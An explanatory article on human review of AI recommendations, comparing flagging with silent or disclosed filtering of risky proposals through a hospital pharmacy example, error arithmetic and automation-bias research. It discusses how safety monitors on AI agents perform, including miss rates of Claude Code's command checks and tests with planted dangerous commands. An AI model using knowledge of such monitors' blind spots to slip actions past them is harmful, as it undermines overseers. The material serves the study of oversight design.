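# Flagging or filtering risky AI recommendations before human review

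## How AI proposals reach a reviewer, and where a risk screen acts

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system suggests what to do and a person decides whether it happens. Hospitals, pharmacies and public offices use it where a mistake would be serious and someone has to answer for the result. Many of these systems also check automatically whether each recommendation looks dangerous or wrong before it reaches the person. If a recommendation fails this check, designers have to choose whether the system shows it with a warning or withholds it.

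The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned in a briefing on human oversight that adding a human to a decision process does not inherently produce better outcomes, and that oversight needs a structure that accounts for the system's limits and for how people handle its output. What the reviewer sees is a large part of that structure.

### The parts, in order

A hospital might use an AI system to suggest changes to its patients' drug orders. The system reads the charts overnight and suggests lowering the dose of one patient's blood thinner because her kidneys are clearing it more slowly, stopping one of two drugs that do the same job, and starting a potassium supplement. Each suggestion is a *proposal*, an AI-generated recommendation put forward for a human decision, and the AI system that produces the proposals is the *generator*. The *reviewer*, in this case a pharmacist,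 approves, rejects or chooses among them. An approved proposal becomes an order that a nurse acts on, while the existing order stands if the pharmacist rejects the proposal.

The *risk screen* sits between the generator and the pharmacist. It gives each proposal *x* a score *s(x)*, say from 0 to 1, that estimates its risk. The hospital sets a threshold *t*, say 0.7, and treats a proposal as concerning when *s(x)* ≥ *t*. With a lower *t*, the screen catches more bad proposals but also more good ones that merely look odd.

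The score need not come from a learned model. Many clinical screens are lists of rules that check, for example, whether the patient is pregnant or allergic to the drug, so the score has only two values. *The Missing Layer* (2026) includes such a rule in a worked specification for a dosing adviser. Before the adviser issues any dosing recommendation, the software compares the drug with the patient's allergies and current medication. A clinical safety committee has authority over the specification, and the medical director and the head of information security must sign it off. People are therefore responsible for the automatic check, but they approve it in advance for patients in general, without seeing the individual patient's chart.

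### Annotation, silent filtering and disclosed filtering

*Annotation*, or flagging, leaves a concerning proposal in view with a mark, a score or a reason attached. The pharmacist reads the proposal and the warning, and can still approve the proposal.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that adds fairly full annotations to chatbot answers. A second language model, by default from a different company than the chatbot, audits each exchange, and a small label then appears under the answer. If the audit has found a problem, the user can click the label to open a panel with the problem's type, its severity and a short explanation, and the tool highlights the passages that support the finding. The tool doesn't change the answer, and the user can carry on without dealing with the warning. If the audit finds nothing, the label still appears with a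 note that no issues were detected, which shows that an annotation scheme can mark acceptable items as well as concerning ones. Users can also adjust the tool's sensitivity, so the people who receive the warnings control something like the threshold. A hospital might or might not want to give its pharmacists that control.

*Filtering* removes a concerning proposal before the reviewer sees it. It is *silent* if nobody tells the reviewer about the removal and *disclosed* if somebody does. Under silent filtering, the pharmacist cannot tell whether the screen removed a proposal or the generator never made one, because the list has nothing for that patient in either case.

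Disclosure can be more or less detailed. The pharmacist can do very little with a line reading "3 proposals withheld today". If the system names the patients and the reasons, she knows where to look. If she can also open a withheld proposal and approve it, the arrangement is a form of annotation that requires an extra click.

It also matters who receives the notice. The dosing adviser in *The Missing Layer* blocks a recommendation that conflicts with the patient's allergies or medication and writes a high-severity entry to an escalation queue. Somebody presumably reads that entry, but if the clinician who asked about the dose does not, she makes her decision without knowing that a recommendation was blocked.

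One working system uses both methods on the same screen. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, which Amazon Pharmacy built to help technicians turn a prescriber's shorthand into instructions a patient can follow. When a technician opens a prescription, MEDIC suggests a wording. It stops short of a suggestion if any of five safety rules fires:

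- the draft conflicts with the pharmacy's medication database
- a component such as the dose has more than one value
- there is a dose but no verb
- the frequency is missing
- the drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose

That is filtering, and it is not a rare event: on a set of 1,200 prescriptions the rules let a suggestion through in about 80% of cases, a figure the company rounded to the nearest multiple of 20%. Whether the technician experiences it as silent or disclosed depends on what the screen shows in place of the suggestion, because an empty box could equally mean that the software had nothing to offer. MEDIC's other function is annotation. As the technician types, the software compares her wording with the prescriber's and flags any clinical mismatch, and she can still change the text or leave it. (The flag here falls on a human's work, and the filter on the machine's.)

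The basic difference between annotation and filtering is who makes the final decision on a concerning proposal. The reviewer makes it under annotation, but a filter removes the proposal before review, so the decision rests indirectly with the people who wrote the screen's rules and set its threshold.

### The four outcomes of a screen

A screen that sorts proposals into concerning and acceptable can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. In the hospital, a *caught error* is a harmful or wrong proposal that the screen treats as concerning, such as starting a drug to which the patient is allergic. A *false alarm* is a sound proposal that the screen treats as concerning, such as a morphine dose that would be dangerous for most people but is right for a patient who has built up tolerance over long treatment. An *uncaught error* is a harmful or wrong proposal that the screen passes as acceptable.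 Pais and colleagues give a possible example from transcription, in which methotrexate at 20 mg "once weekly" becomes "once daily", an error that can kill. A screen that checked only the size of a single dose would pass it, because each dose is still 20 mg.

| Outcome | Proposal | Screen's result | Under annotation | Under filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught error | Harmful or wrong | Concerning | Reviewer sees it with a mark and decides | Reviewer never sees it |
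| False alarm | Sound | Concerning | Reviewer sees it with a mark and may still approve it | Reviewer never sees it |
| Uncaught error | Harmful or wrong | Acceptable | Reviewer sees it without a warning and decides | Reviewer sees it without a warning and decides |
| Sound proposal passed | Sound | Acceptable | Reviewer sees it without a warning and decides | Reviewer sees it without a warning and decides |

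The names describe what the screen did, and the final outcome can differ. A pharmacist can approve a caught error despite the warning under annotation, and she can spot and reject an uncaught error under either design.

The last two rows are the same under both designs. Filtering can't remove errors that the screen misses, so the pharmacist still sees them. The choice between flagging and filtering can affect how many of these errors get through only by changing how the pharmacist reads proposals that carry no warning.

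### Ranking, blocking and automatic approval

Several other arrangements look like annotation or filtering and behave differently.

A hospital could rank concerning proposals last, so that a pharmacist who reads the whole list still sees them. Ranking differs from flagging. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of how officials might check applications for American food aid before payment, uses a risk score to order whole cases and flags to direct the official to a specific problem within a case. In its combined design, officials check every flag, starting with the riskiest cases, and then review the unflagged cases in the same order. The riskiest cases come first because the officials are looking for errors. A hospital that wanted its pharmacists to reach the useful proposals quickly might do the reverse.

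When a reviewer stops before the end of a ranked list, the items ranked last are effectively removed. People who screen scientific literature know this because their software sorts thousands of records by likely relevance, and they don't intend to read them all. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews of research, therefore asks teams to test the tool on a pilot set, set a target such as finding 95% of the relevant records, and write down an explicit rule for when to stop. A pharmacist with forty proposals and time for twenty-five also stops partway, but nobody chose her stopping point, and it changes with her workload.

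A check can also act later, by blocking an action after a reviewer has approved it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating a recommendation, a decision and the execution of that decision, and they place their main control at the moment of action. In the hospital, this would be an ordering system that refuses to send an approved order above some absolute dose limit. *ClinGuard* (2026) proposes a layer of fixed rules over actions such as writing orders and sending referrals, though so far only as a proof of concept outside live care. It argues for this layer on the grounds that human review depends on attention and is open to automation bias, in which people rely on an automatic aid instead of checking for themselves. A block after approval takes the final decision away from the pharmacist, but she has already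 read the proposal and formed a view of it, so she can call to contest the refusal if the system reports it. Under silent filtering, she can't contest the removal of a proposal because she never sees it.

Automatic approval reverses filtering by sending proposals that look safe straight through as orders, so the pharmacist reviews only the rest. This appeals because it saves review time. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) observes that AI drafting tools often shift the clinician's burden from drafting to reviewing, until approval is the bottleneck. Its own design still lets the AI draft but not approve. The review article *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* similarly recommends that medication alerts go to a clinician and that the software not change the drugs itself.

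The caution makes sense given the table above. Under automatic approval, an error the screen misses reaches the patient without any human having seen it, whereas under filtering the pharmacist at least sees it. A hospital that filtered out the concerning proposals and automatically approved the acceptable ones would have no human review.

### Queues and menus

So far the pharmacist has faced a *queue*, a series of separate proposals that she approves or rejects one by one. The generator could also give her a *menu*, a set of alternatives for a single decision, such as four antibiotics for one patient's infection.

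Some clinical tools already pair a menu of options with a filter. *OG-Rank* (2025) ranks candidate orders for a clinician and combines the ranking with rule-based vetoes for risks such as allergies, pregnancy and blood-thinning treatment. *JEDA* (2025) retrieves candidate orders from the conversation between clinician and patient and recommends applying similar filters to the results. Both require a clinician to confirm an order before it takes effect. *JEDA* also returns only the top *k* candidates, a number set in advance, so it drops the rest before any risk rule applies.

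When a screen wrongly removes a sound recommendation from a queue, its benefit is lost. The patient whose blood thinner needed a lower dose, for example, stays on the old dose. The loss can be serious, but it affects only her and leaves her where she would have been without the AI, and the pharmacist may still notice her kidney results on an ordinary round. The loss is milder when MEDIC withholds a suggestion, because the technician still has the prescription and can type the directions herself.

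A screening error is harder to correct when the reviewer chooses from a menu. Suppose that only one of the four antibiotics is right for the patient, and it is a penicillin. Her record has an allergy entry from a childhood rash, but she has since taken penicillins without trouble. The screen removes the drug because it matches the allergy entry. If the pharmacist has to pick from the remaining options, the decision will be wrong regardless of the pharmacist's skill.

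In practice she can usually reject all the options or write in a different drug, and the outcome then depends on whether she thinks of the missing option. She has a reason to think of it if she is told that something was removed, but otherwise the list looks complete.

Thresholds cause another problem when the AI offers a menu of options. The reviewer compares the options with each other, and the best available treatment for a grave illness may be quite dangerous. A screen that scores each option separately can therefore remove the least bad one, or all of them. A fixed limit on acceptable risk makes more sense in a queue, where the natural comparison is between the proposal and doing nothing.

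### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. The *types* are the stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The *levels* are how much of the work the machine does at each stage. The familiar scale for choosing and acting has ten levels. At level 1 the human gets no help. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, at level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without approval. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only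 if its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the human.

The pharmacist's queue is at level 5. Annotation automates more of the information analysis but leaves the choice of action at level 5. Filtering keeps acceptable proposals at level 5, but the computer has already rejected the concerning ones. For those, disclosed filtering corresponds roughly to level 7, filtering recorded in a log that the pharmacist may consult if she thinks of it to level 8, and fully silent filtering to level 10. The fit is a little loose because the scale describes taking actions, while a filter prevents them. When the AI offers a menu of options, filtering moves it only from level 2 to level 3, even though this may remove the only right answer, because the scale measures who has authority rather than what is at stake.

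Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify human involvement differently in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. They treat the human as an oracle, a term from computability theory for an outside source that a program can consult for answers it cannot work out itself. A person may only monitor a process that would run the same without her, give a single answer at the end, or be consulted repeatedly along the way. Approving items in a queue is the second type. If the screen filters out a proposal, the program never consults the reviewer about it.

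None of this predicts how well the pharmacist will review the proposals. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it, but later researchers doubt that the levels capture the change. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber, another human-factors researcher, that models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do, and that the models' predictions often don't match observations in real settings. The scale can show that a silent filter takes a decision away from the pharmacist, but not whether she then reads the remaining proposals more or less carefully.

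## What it means to say that filtering hides errors

Critics of filtering often object that it hides errors, but this can mean several things. The reviewer never sees the errors that the filter catches or the sound recommendations that it removes by mistake. Errors that the filter misses stay on her list, and are hidden only in the looser sense that everything around them appears to have passed a check.

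### Three senses of hiding

Suppose the hospital's generator starts to misread kidney results from one laboratory and proposes doses far too high for the patients tested there. The screen removes most of these proposals because they exceed a dose limit. The pharmacist's list looks as good as it did last month, so she has no reason to suspect the generator. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same problem in industrial plants. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failing system by correcting each disturbance, so nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

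Human checks in hospitals can hide errors in the same way. *An in depth investigation into causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees* (Dornan, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2009) found 11,077 errors in 124,260 medication orders at 19 hospital trusts in north-west England, or 8.9 per 100 orders. Pharmacists intercepted almost all of them before they could affect a patient. In interviews, first-year doctors described pharmacists and nurses as a safety net, and some kept making the same minor errors, usually because they were short of time and knew that somebody would correct them. Doctors interviewed for *A Technological Innovation to Reduce Prescribing Errors Based on Implementation Intentions* reported that a colleague on another shift often corrected their errors with little or no explanation. Like a filter on an AI's recommendations, the pharmacists protected patients from the errors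 but did not stop the doctors from making them.

A false alarm leaves even less evidence. If the screen removes a high morphine dose that was right for a patient with tolerance, nobody gives the dose, so nobody finds out that it would have worked. Machine learning researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), on predicting acute heart disease from ECGs, describes a related problem long known in medicine, where a test's measured accuracy can be biased if only selected patients go on to the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes instances of selective labels in lending, hiring, child welfare and content moderation. A bank, for example, doesn't learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

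The problem gets worse if the hospital trains its screen on the outcomes of approved proposals. An algorithm that never observes the outcome for some group can only extrapolate to that group, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, and the extrapolation may be wrong. Training would not correct such a screen's false alarms. Annotation helps somewhat, because the pharmacist approves some flagged proposals and the hospital then sees what happens to those patients.

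Uncaught errors, such as the mistaken daily methotrexate order, stay on the list under either design. Under annotation, the pharmacist also sees flagged proposals, which remind her that the generator makes dangerous mistakes. Under filtering, she sees only proposals that passed, and she may treat them as already cleared. She could treat unflagged proposals the same way under annotation, so the size and even the direction of the difference between the designs need to be measured.

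### An example with 1,000 proposals

Suppose the generator makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them harmful. The screen catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly marks 10% of the sound ones.

| | Harmful | Sound | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as concerning | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| Passed as acceptable | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |
| All proposals | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The last column follows from standard formulas for diagnostic tests, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out. Write *p* for the share of proposals that are harmful, *Se* (sensitivity) for the share of harmful ones that the screen marks, and *Sp* (specificity) for the share of sound ones that it passes. The harmful share of the marked proposals is then

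*Se·p* / [*Se·p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*)] = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%.

This screen, which seems fairly good, removes more sound proposals than harmful ones. It also cuts the harmful share of the remaining proposals from one in ten to about one in forty.

The 830 unmarked proposals, and the 20 errors among them, are the same under both designs. But the pharmacist reads 1,000 proposals under annotation, 100 of them harmful, and only 830 under filtering, 20 of them harmful. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which is a reason to expect filtering to make her less vigilant. But she also has 170 fewer proposals to read and could spend that time on the others.

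Three quantities decide which design lets through fewer harmful proposals:

- *a* is the share of the 80 flagged harmful proposals that reviewers approve anyway
- *m* is the share of the 20 uncaught errors that they miss under annotation
- *m′* is the share of the same 20 that they miss under filtering

Annotation lets through 80*a* + 20*m* harmful proposals, and filtering lets through 20*m′*. Filtering therefore does better when 20*m′* < 80*a* + 20*m*, which rearranges to

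20(*m′* − *m*) < 80*a*.

The left side is the damage filtering causes by making reviewers less careful, and the right side is the damage annotation causes by leaving dangerous proposals where someone can approve them. Dividing both sides by 20 gives *m′* − *m* < 4*a*.

If reviewers approve 10% of the flagged harmful proposals and miss half of the uncaught errors, annotation lets through 8 + 10 = 18 harmful proposals. Filtering does worse only if reviewers then miss more than 90% of the uncaught errors, which would be a drastic decline in their performance. But if reviewers approve only 2% of the flagged harmful proposals, annotation lets through 11.6, and filtering does worse once *m′* passes 58%. Nobody would notice that rise of eight percentage points without measuring it. If *m* is 50% and *a* is above 12.5%, filtering can't do worse, because annotation lets through more than 20 harmful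 proposals and only 20 remain under filtering.

The factor of 4 is *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of harmful proposals that the screen catches. The general condition is *m′* − *m* < *a·c*/(1 − *c*), so the factor is 1 for a screen that catches half of harmful proposals and 19 for one that catches 95%. A better screen therefore strengthens the case for filtering, if reviewers treat its flags the same way. But reviewers could learn to obey a good screen, which would lower *a*.

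Designers can move this factor, at a price in false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on the commands that Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, wants to run on a developer's computer. The first stage errs towards blocking. On its own it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage looks again, with more reasoning, at whatever the first stage blocked. With both stages the false alarms fell to 0.4%, but the misses rose to 17%. On the 1,000 proposals above, the first stage alone would lose about 77 sound proposals and leave 7 harmful ones, while the full check would lose about 4 and leave 17. The factor in the inequality drops from about 14 to about 5. (The miss rates rest on only 52 real dangerous actions, so they are rough.)

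The inequality also counts every harmful proposal equally. If the errors the screen catches are on average three times as damaging as those it misses, the right side triples. Dose limits and allergy rules probably do catch the more serious errors, so a hospital would need to grade its errors by severity before using the inequality.

### How the numbers look in one experiment

Another Anthropic test gives a value for *m*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a coding task in which 1,053 testers, hired by a research vendor, approved or refused the assistant's commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers refused only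 6 of the 116 that it let through. They missed the other 110, so *m* is about 95%.

With those numbers, annotation would let through 937*a* + 110 dangerous commands, and filtering would let through at most 116. Reviewers already miss 110 of the 116 dangerous commands that the screen doesn't catch, so filtering could add at most six misses. Filtering would do worse overall only if reviewers approved fewer than 6 of the 937 flagged commands under annotation, or about 0.6%, and missed nearly all of the 116 under filtering.

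Applying that result directly to a pharmacy would be rash. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were working in an unfamiliar environment with no project of their own at stake. They also saw no flags, so the study doesn't measure *a*. Its *m* comes from people reviewing without a screen, and may differ from the *m* of people who see flags on other items.

The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the check caught, or about 15%, but only about 5% of those it missed. The commands it missed seem to have been harder for people as well, whereas the usual case for human review assumes that people catch what machines miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives that assumption some support. In its experiments, AI agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical and scientific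 sense. Similarly, a pharmacist who knows that methotrexate for arthritis is a weekly drug knows something that a rule about single doses doesn't include, so her *m* could be well below 95%.

Neither study measures *m′* − *m*, the change that filtering itself causes. Some evidence suggests that presentation alone can shift a reviewer's standards. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared an interface built around recommendations with one built around hypotheses in a web experiment with 290 people. Performance was identical, but the people who got recommendations required less evidence before they judged, and their errors were distributed differently. Experts were as susceptible as novices. Neither interface filtered anything, so the experiment doesn't measure *m′*. It does suggest that a hospital could find no difference in overall accuracy between the two designs and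 miss that its pharmacists had started to make a more dangerous kind of mistake.

### The sound proposals that filtering loses

So far the comparison leaves out the 90 false alarms. Filtering loses all of them. Annotation loses some too, because a flag will put reviewers off proposals that they would otherwise have approved. If they reject a share *r* of the 90 because of the flag, annotation loses 90*r*, and filtering loses 90(1 − *r*) more than that. (A sound proposal that the reviewer would have rejected even without a flag is no cost of either design, so it should come out of the count.)

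If *r* is 40%, annotation loses 36 sound proposals and filtering loses 54 more. If *a* is again 10% and filtering raises *m* from 50% to 60%, annotation lets through 18 harmful proposals and filtering lets through 12. Filtering therefore prevents 6 harmful approvals but loses 54 more sound proposals, or nine for each approval prevented. That tradeoff is good if the harmful approvals are overdoses and the sound proposals are minor adjustments, but poor if the sound proposals include stopping drugs that are hurting people.

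The values of *a* and *r* are linked. If a pharmacist rejects every flagged proposal, *a* is 0 and *r* is 100%, and she makes the same decisions on those proposals as the filter would, but spends time reading them. If she ignores the flags, she saves every sound proposal but approves harmful ones as often as she would if the hospital had no screen. Annotation is better than filtering on these 170 proposals only to the extent that she can tell the 80 from the 90.

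### The argument against filtering

The inequality can show how much extra inattention filtering can afford, but it can't explain why inattention would rise. Behind the objection that filtering hides errors there is an argument with four premises:

1. The removed proposals carry information that reviewers need.
2. Reviewers cannot infer that information from what remains.
3. Reviewers would use it well if they saw it.
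4. No other channel supplies it.

The argument depends on all four. If any one fails, losing the false alarms is still a drawback of filtering, but hiding the errors it catches does the reviewer little harm.

There is decent evidence that knowing how an AI fails can be valuable. According to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), people learn over many interactions when they can trust a system, and this can greatly improve their joint results. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a user study with a game-playing AI that researchers had rigged to fail in particular situations, such as when an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood the pattern could draw the enemies out of that quadrant before the AI failed.

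But a pharmacist under filtering works with the generator and the screen together, so she needs to know which errors get through both. If the screen stops every tenfold overdose, knowing that the generator proposes them doesn't help her and might send her looking for the wrong thing. The removed proposals therefore matter to her mainly when caught and uncaught errors have a common cause. This is true of the misread kidney results, where the screen catches the enormous doses but passes the moderately excessive ones, so seeing an enormous dose would warn her to look for moderate excesses. A hospital could find out how common this is by sorting both kinds of error by cause. Researchers could then show some reviewers caught errors with the same cause as the uncaught ones, show others unrelated caught errors, and compare how many uncaught errors each group misses.

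As for inference, a reviewer could in principle work out the generator's error rate from the number of proposals withheld. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the formula that epidemiologists use to correct a count from an imperfect test:

true share = (marked share + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

In the example, the screen marks 17% of proposals, *Sp* is 0.9 and *Se* is 0.8. The estimated error rate is therefore (0.17 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.7 = 10%, which matches the true rate. A pharmacist who knew the screen's *Sp* and *Se* could calculate this from a notice that reads "170 of 1,000 withheld".

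She is unlikely to know these rates, and small mistakes about them matter a great deal. If the screen really marks 17% of sound proposals, the same 170 marked proposals could come from a generator that made no harmful ones. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the lack of good information about these rates is perhaps the largest barrier to using the formula. In their own example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the corrected estimate was 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity estimate, which was based on only 32 uninfected people.

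Reviewers who knew the exact error rate still wouldn't know that the errors all came from one laboratory. Silent filtering doesn't even show them how many proposals were removed, and *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) found that many people disregard evidence they can't see, even when they know how the evidence was selected. The direct way to test whether filtering hides errors is to ask reviewers who have worked with a filter for some weeks how often the generator goes wrong, and in what ways, and compare their answers with the record of removed proposals. Half of the reviewers should be told how many proposals were removed.

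The best reason to doubt that reviewers would make good use of the removed proposals is that people often generalise badly about AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimate an AI's performance relative to their own and expect its abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence otherwise. A pharmacist who expects this correlation might see one absurd potassium dose and start rejecting sound advice about blood thinners.

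Extra information about an AI can also lead people to make less use of their own knowledge. In the experiment behind *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 participants played hiring managers and judged each candidate before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants could see one feature of the candidate that the AI could not, and the experimenters told them so. As the title states, people trusted the AI more when they saw its reasoning, and they made less use of what only they knew. Showing people the AI's errors might well lower their trust instead, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that more context improves judgement.

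*Improving feedback on junior doctors' prescribing errors* (Reynolds, Jheeta and colleagues, 2016) describes a hospital project that tried something close to the remedy that critics of filtering want, although with human prescribers. Because doctors are often unaware of their prescribing errors, the project gave junior doctors name stamps so that pharmacists could trace each order, taught pharmacists how to give feedback on individual errors, and sent fortnightly emails about common or serious ones. The doctors in a focus group liked it, and one said "it feels like I'm making less errors now". However, the analysis over time found no significant effect, and the error rate over the study was 15.2% of orders at that hospital and 15.1% at the comparison hospital. The intervention may have been too weak, since about half the pharmacists attended a training session in person.

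The people who got that feedback had written the orders themselves, and spotting someone else's error is a different skill. The game study shows that people can use knowledge of a failure when the pattern is simple and stable. Settling the question for reviewers would take a randomised comparison that counts the errors missed by both the filter and the reviewer, because the focus group shows that people's sense of improvement can be a poor guide to the error rate.

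### Logs, audits and other channels

The last premise is probably the weakest, because a system can remove a proposal from the reviewer's list and still keep it for somebody else. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety check for AI agents, blocks an unsafe answer before the user receives it and lets the operators trace the blocked case back to the events that led to it. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the check sends feedback on a blocked action to the agent, which can try again. A person gets an alert, with the complete history, only after the agent has used up its retries, so the person is not alerted to failures that the agent fixed.

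Storing the removed proposals is not enough to measure the screen's errors. A dashboard might show that the screen blocked 17% of proposals this week, but *Persona Guardrail* (2026) cautions that block rates are not error rates, and that estimating error rates takes examples with known answers or independent judgements. Somebody has to read the proposals. Estimating false alarms takes fairly little reading. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), on errors in AI-labelled data, notes that the flagged pile is small and that reading a sample of it directly gives the share of false positives. In one application that it examines, the researchers read only flagged records, and nobody measured the miss rate. The hospital might be tempted to do the same, because it could estimate its false alarms by reading some of the 170 removed proposals, while the 20 uncaught errors are scattered among the 830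 that passed.

Automatic channels also miss errors. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working AI agent system with 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks, all of which kept passing during most of its silent failures. The most productive way to detect those failures was for a person to look at the output as a user would. The sample consists of failures that the tests missed, so it overstates the human's advantage, but the developers still set aside half an hour a week for this kind of review. The reviewer could be an auditor with time to read rather than the pharmacist in the middle of her queue.

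A hospital could test the claim that filtering hides errors by planting a fault in the recommendation generator during a simulation and timing how long staff take to report it. If they find the fault as quickly with a filter and a log as with flags, the claim is false for that hospital. The claim would still hold if nobody opened the log.

### Who needs the information

The pharmacist deciding on one patient's potassium supplement may well need to know about a proposal that the screen removed for that patient, though she doesn't need to know that the generator got another patient's blood thinner wrong. A bad proposal can rest on a good observation. For example, the generator may have correctly detected that the patient's potassium was low and then suggested a dangerous dose. If the screen removes the whole proposal, the pharmacist loses the observation along with the dose. A filter could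 avoid this by withholding the suggested dose and still showing the laboratory result.

The people responsible for the generator and the screen need to see the pattern of errors, which annotation doesn't automatically show them. If ten pharmacists share the 1,000 proposals equally, each sees about 8 of the 80 caught errors, and the faulty laboratory may account for two or three of those. Each pharmacist simply rejects them. Unless somebody collects the rejections, the hospital can show every error to a reviewer and still not learn that the generator has a fault.

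*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a ledger of 118 failures, nearly all from a period of about six weeks, that the maintainer of a set of AI coding agents kept and sorted by category. Stale documentation accounted for 48 of them and kept causing failures throughout the period, which suggests a repair at the source that no single failure would have made obvious. The logs also showed that a guard script had blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders. The count doesn't show whether the script should have blocked the other six, but it let the maintainer know to review them.

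In the hospital, the equivalent person sits on the clinical safety committee that approved the screen's rules. The committee can read the removed proposals whether or not the pharmacist sees them, but those don't include the errors the screen missed. Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system itself isn't working. Here the pharmacist has to notice, because she reads the proposals that pass. Under both annotation and filtering, the committee depends on her to report the harmful ones she rejects.

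## Automation bias in people who check AI output

The pharmacist can report a harmful proposal only if she notices it, and people who work with a mostly reliable automatic aid tend to miss problems they would catch without it. They also tend to follow its advice even when better evidence on the same screen contradicts it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in pilots and defined it as the errors people make when they use automatic cues as a shortcut instead of checking carefully.

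A *commission error* means following automatic advice that is wrong, such as when the pharmacist approves a tenfold overdose because the AI proposed it. An *omission error* means failing to notice or act on a problem because no automatic aid pointed to it. The pharmacist might overlook a patient's failing kidneys because the AI proposed nothing for him.

### Complacency and anchoring

*Complacency* means monitoring an automatic system less than the task requires. A pharmacist who has stopped opening her patients' charts is complacent even in a week when every proposal is sound, whereas automation bias shows only in errors. Automation bias can also occur without complacency. Experiments suggest that people follow wrong recommendations for three reasons: they don't check all the relevant information, they check it but discount whatever contradicts the aid, or they look at the contradiction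 without taking it in. Only the first is complacency, so a hospital that counted how many charts its pharmacists open would miss the other two.

*Anchoring* means staying too close to the first value one sees. Suppose the right dose is 5 mg and the AI proposes 20 mg. A pharmacist sees that this is too high but lowers it only to 15 mg. The recommendation has raised her answer even though she didn't accept it. A colleague's suggestion of 20 mg could have had the same effect. This mostly happens when reviewers can edit a proposal, since someone who can only approve or reject has no number to adjust. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that anchoring on AI output gets worse when people have little time.

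### A reviewer with two automatic aids

In most experiments on automation bias, each person works with one aid. The pharmacist has two, a generator that makes recommendations and a risk screen that flags the risky ones. When she approves an unflagged overdose, she makes a commission error with respect to the generator, because she follows its wrong advice, and an omission error with respect to the screen, because she misses a danger it didn't flag.

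| What the pharmacist does | Error towards the generator | Error towards the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a harmful proposal with no flag | Commission | Omission |
| Approves a harmful proposal despite a flag | Commission | None |
| Rejects a sound proposal because of a flag | None | Commission |
| Misses a problem that no proposal mentions | Omission | None |

(The table assumes that she relies on the aid in question. She could also approve a bad dose because she doesn't know the drug, and that would be an ordinary mistake.)

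The remedy depends on which aid the reviewer trusts. If she approves an overdose because she trusts the generator, showing her the generator's past mistakes might help. If she approves it because she trusts the screen, she needs to know what the screen can't check, such as how often the patient takes each dose. Showing her many overdoses that the screen caught could backfire, because they are good evidence that the screen works.

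Silent filtering may change which aid the reviewer relies on. She can't rely on a screen she hasn't been told about, but she can easily come to rely too much on the generator. In the example with 1,000 proposals, 2.4% of the proposals she sees would be wrong, while the generator's true error rate is 10%. Under annotation or disclosed filtering, she knows about the screen, so she may over-rely on both the screen and the generator.

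### The flight-simulation experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) established the effect with a proper control group, comparing people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. The details come from Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA that covers this and four related studies.

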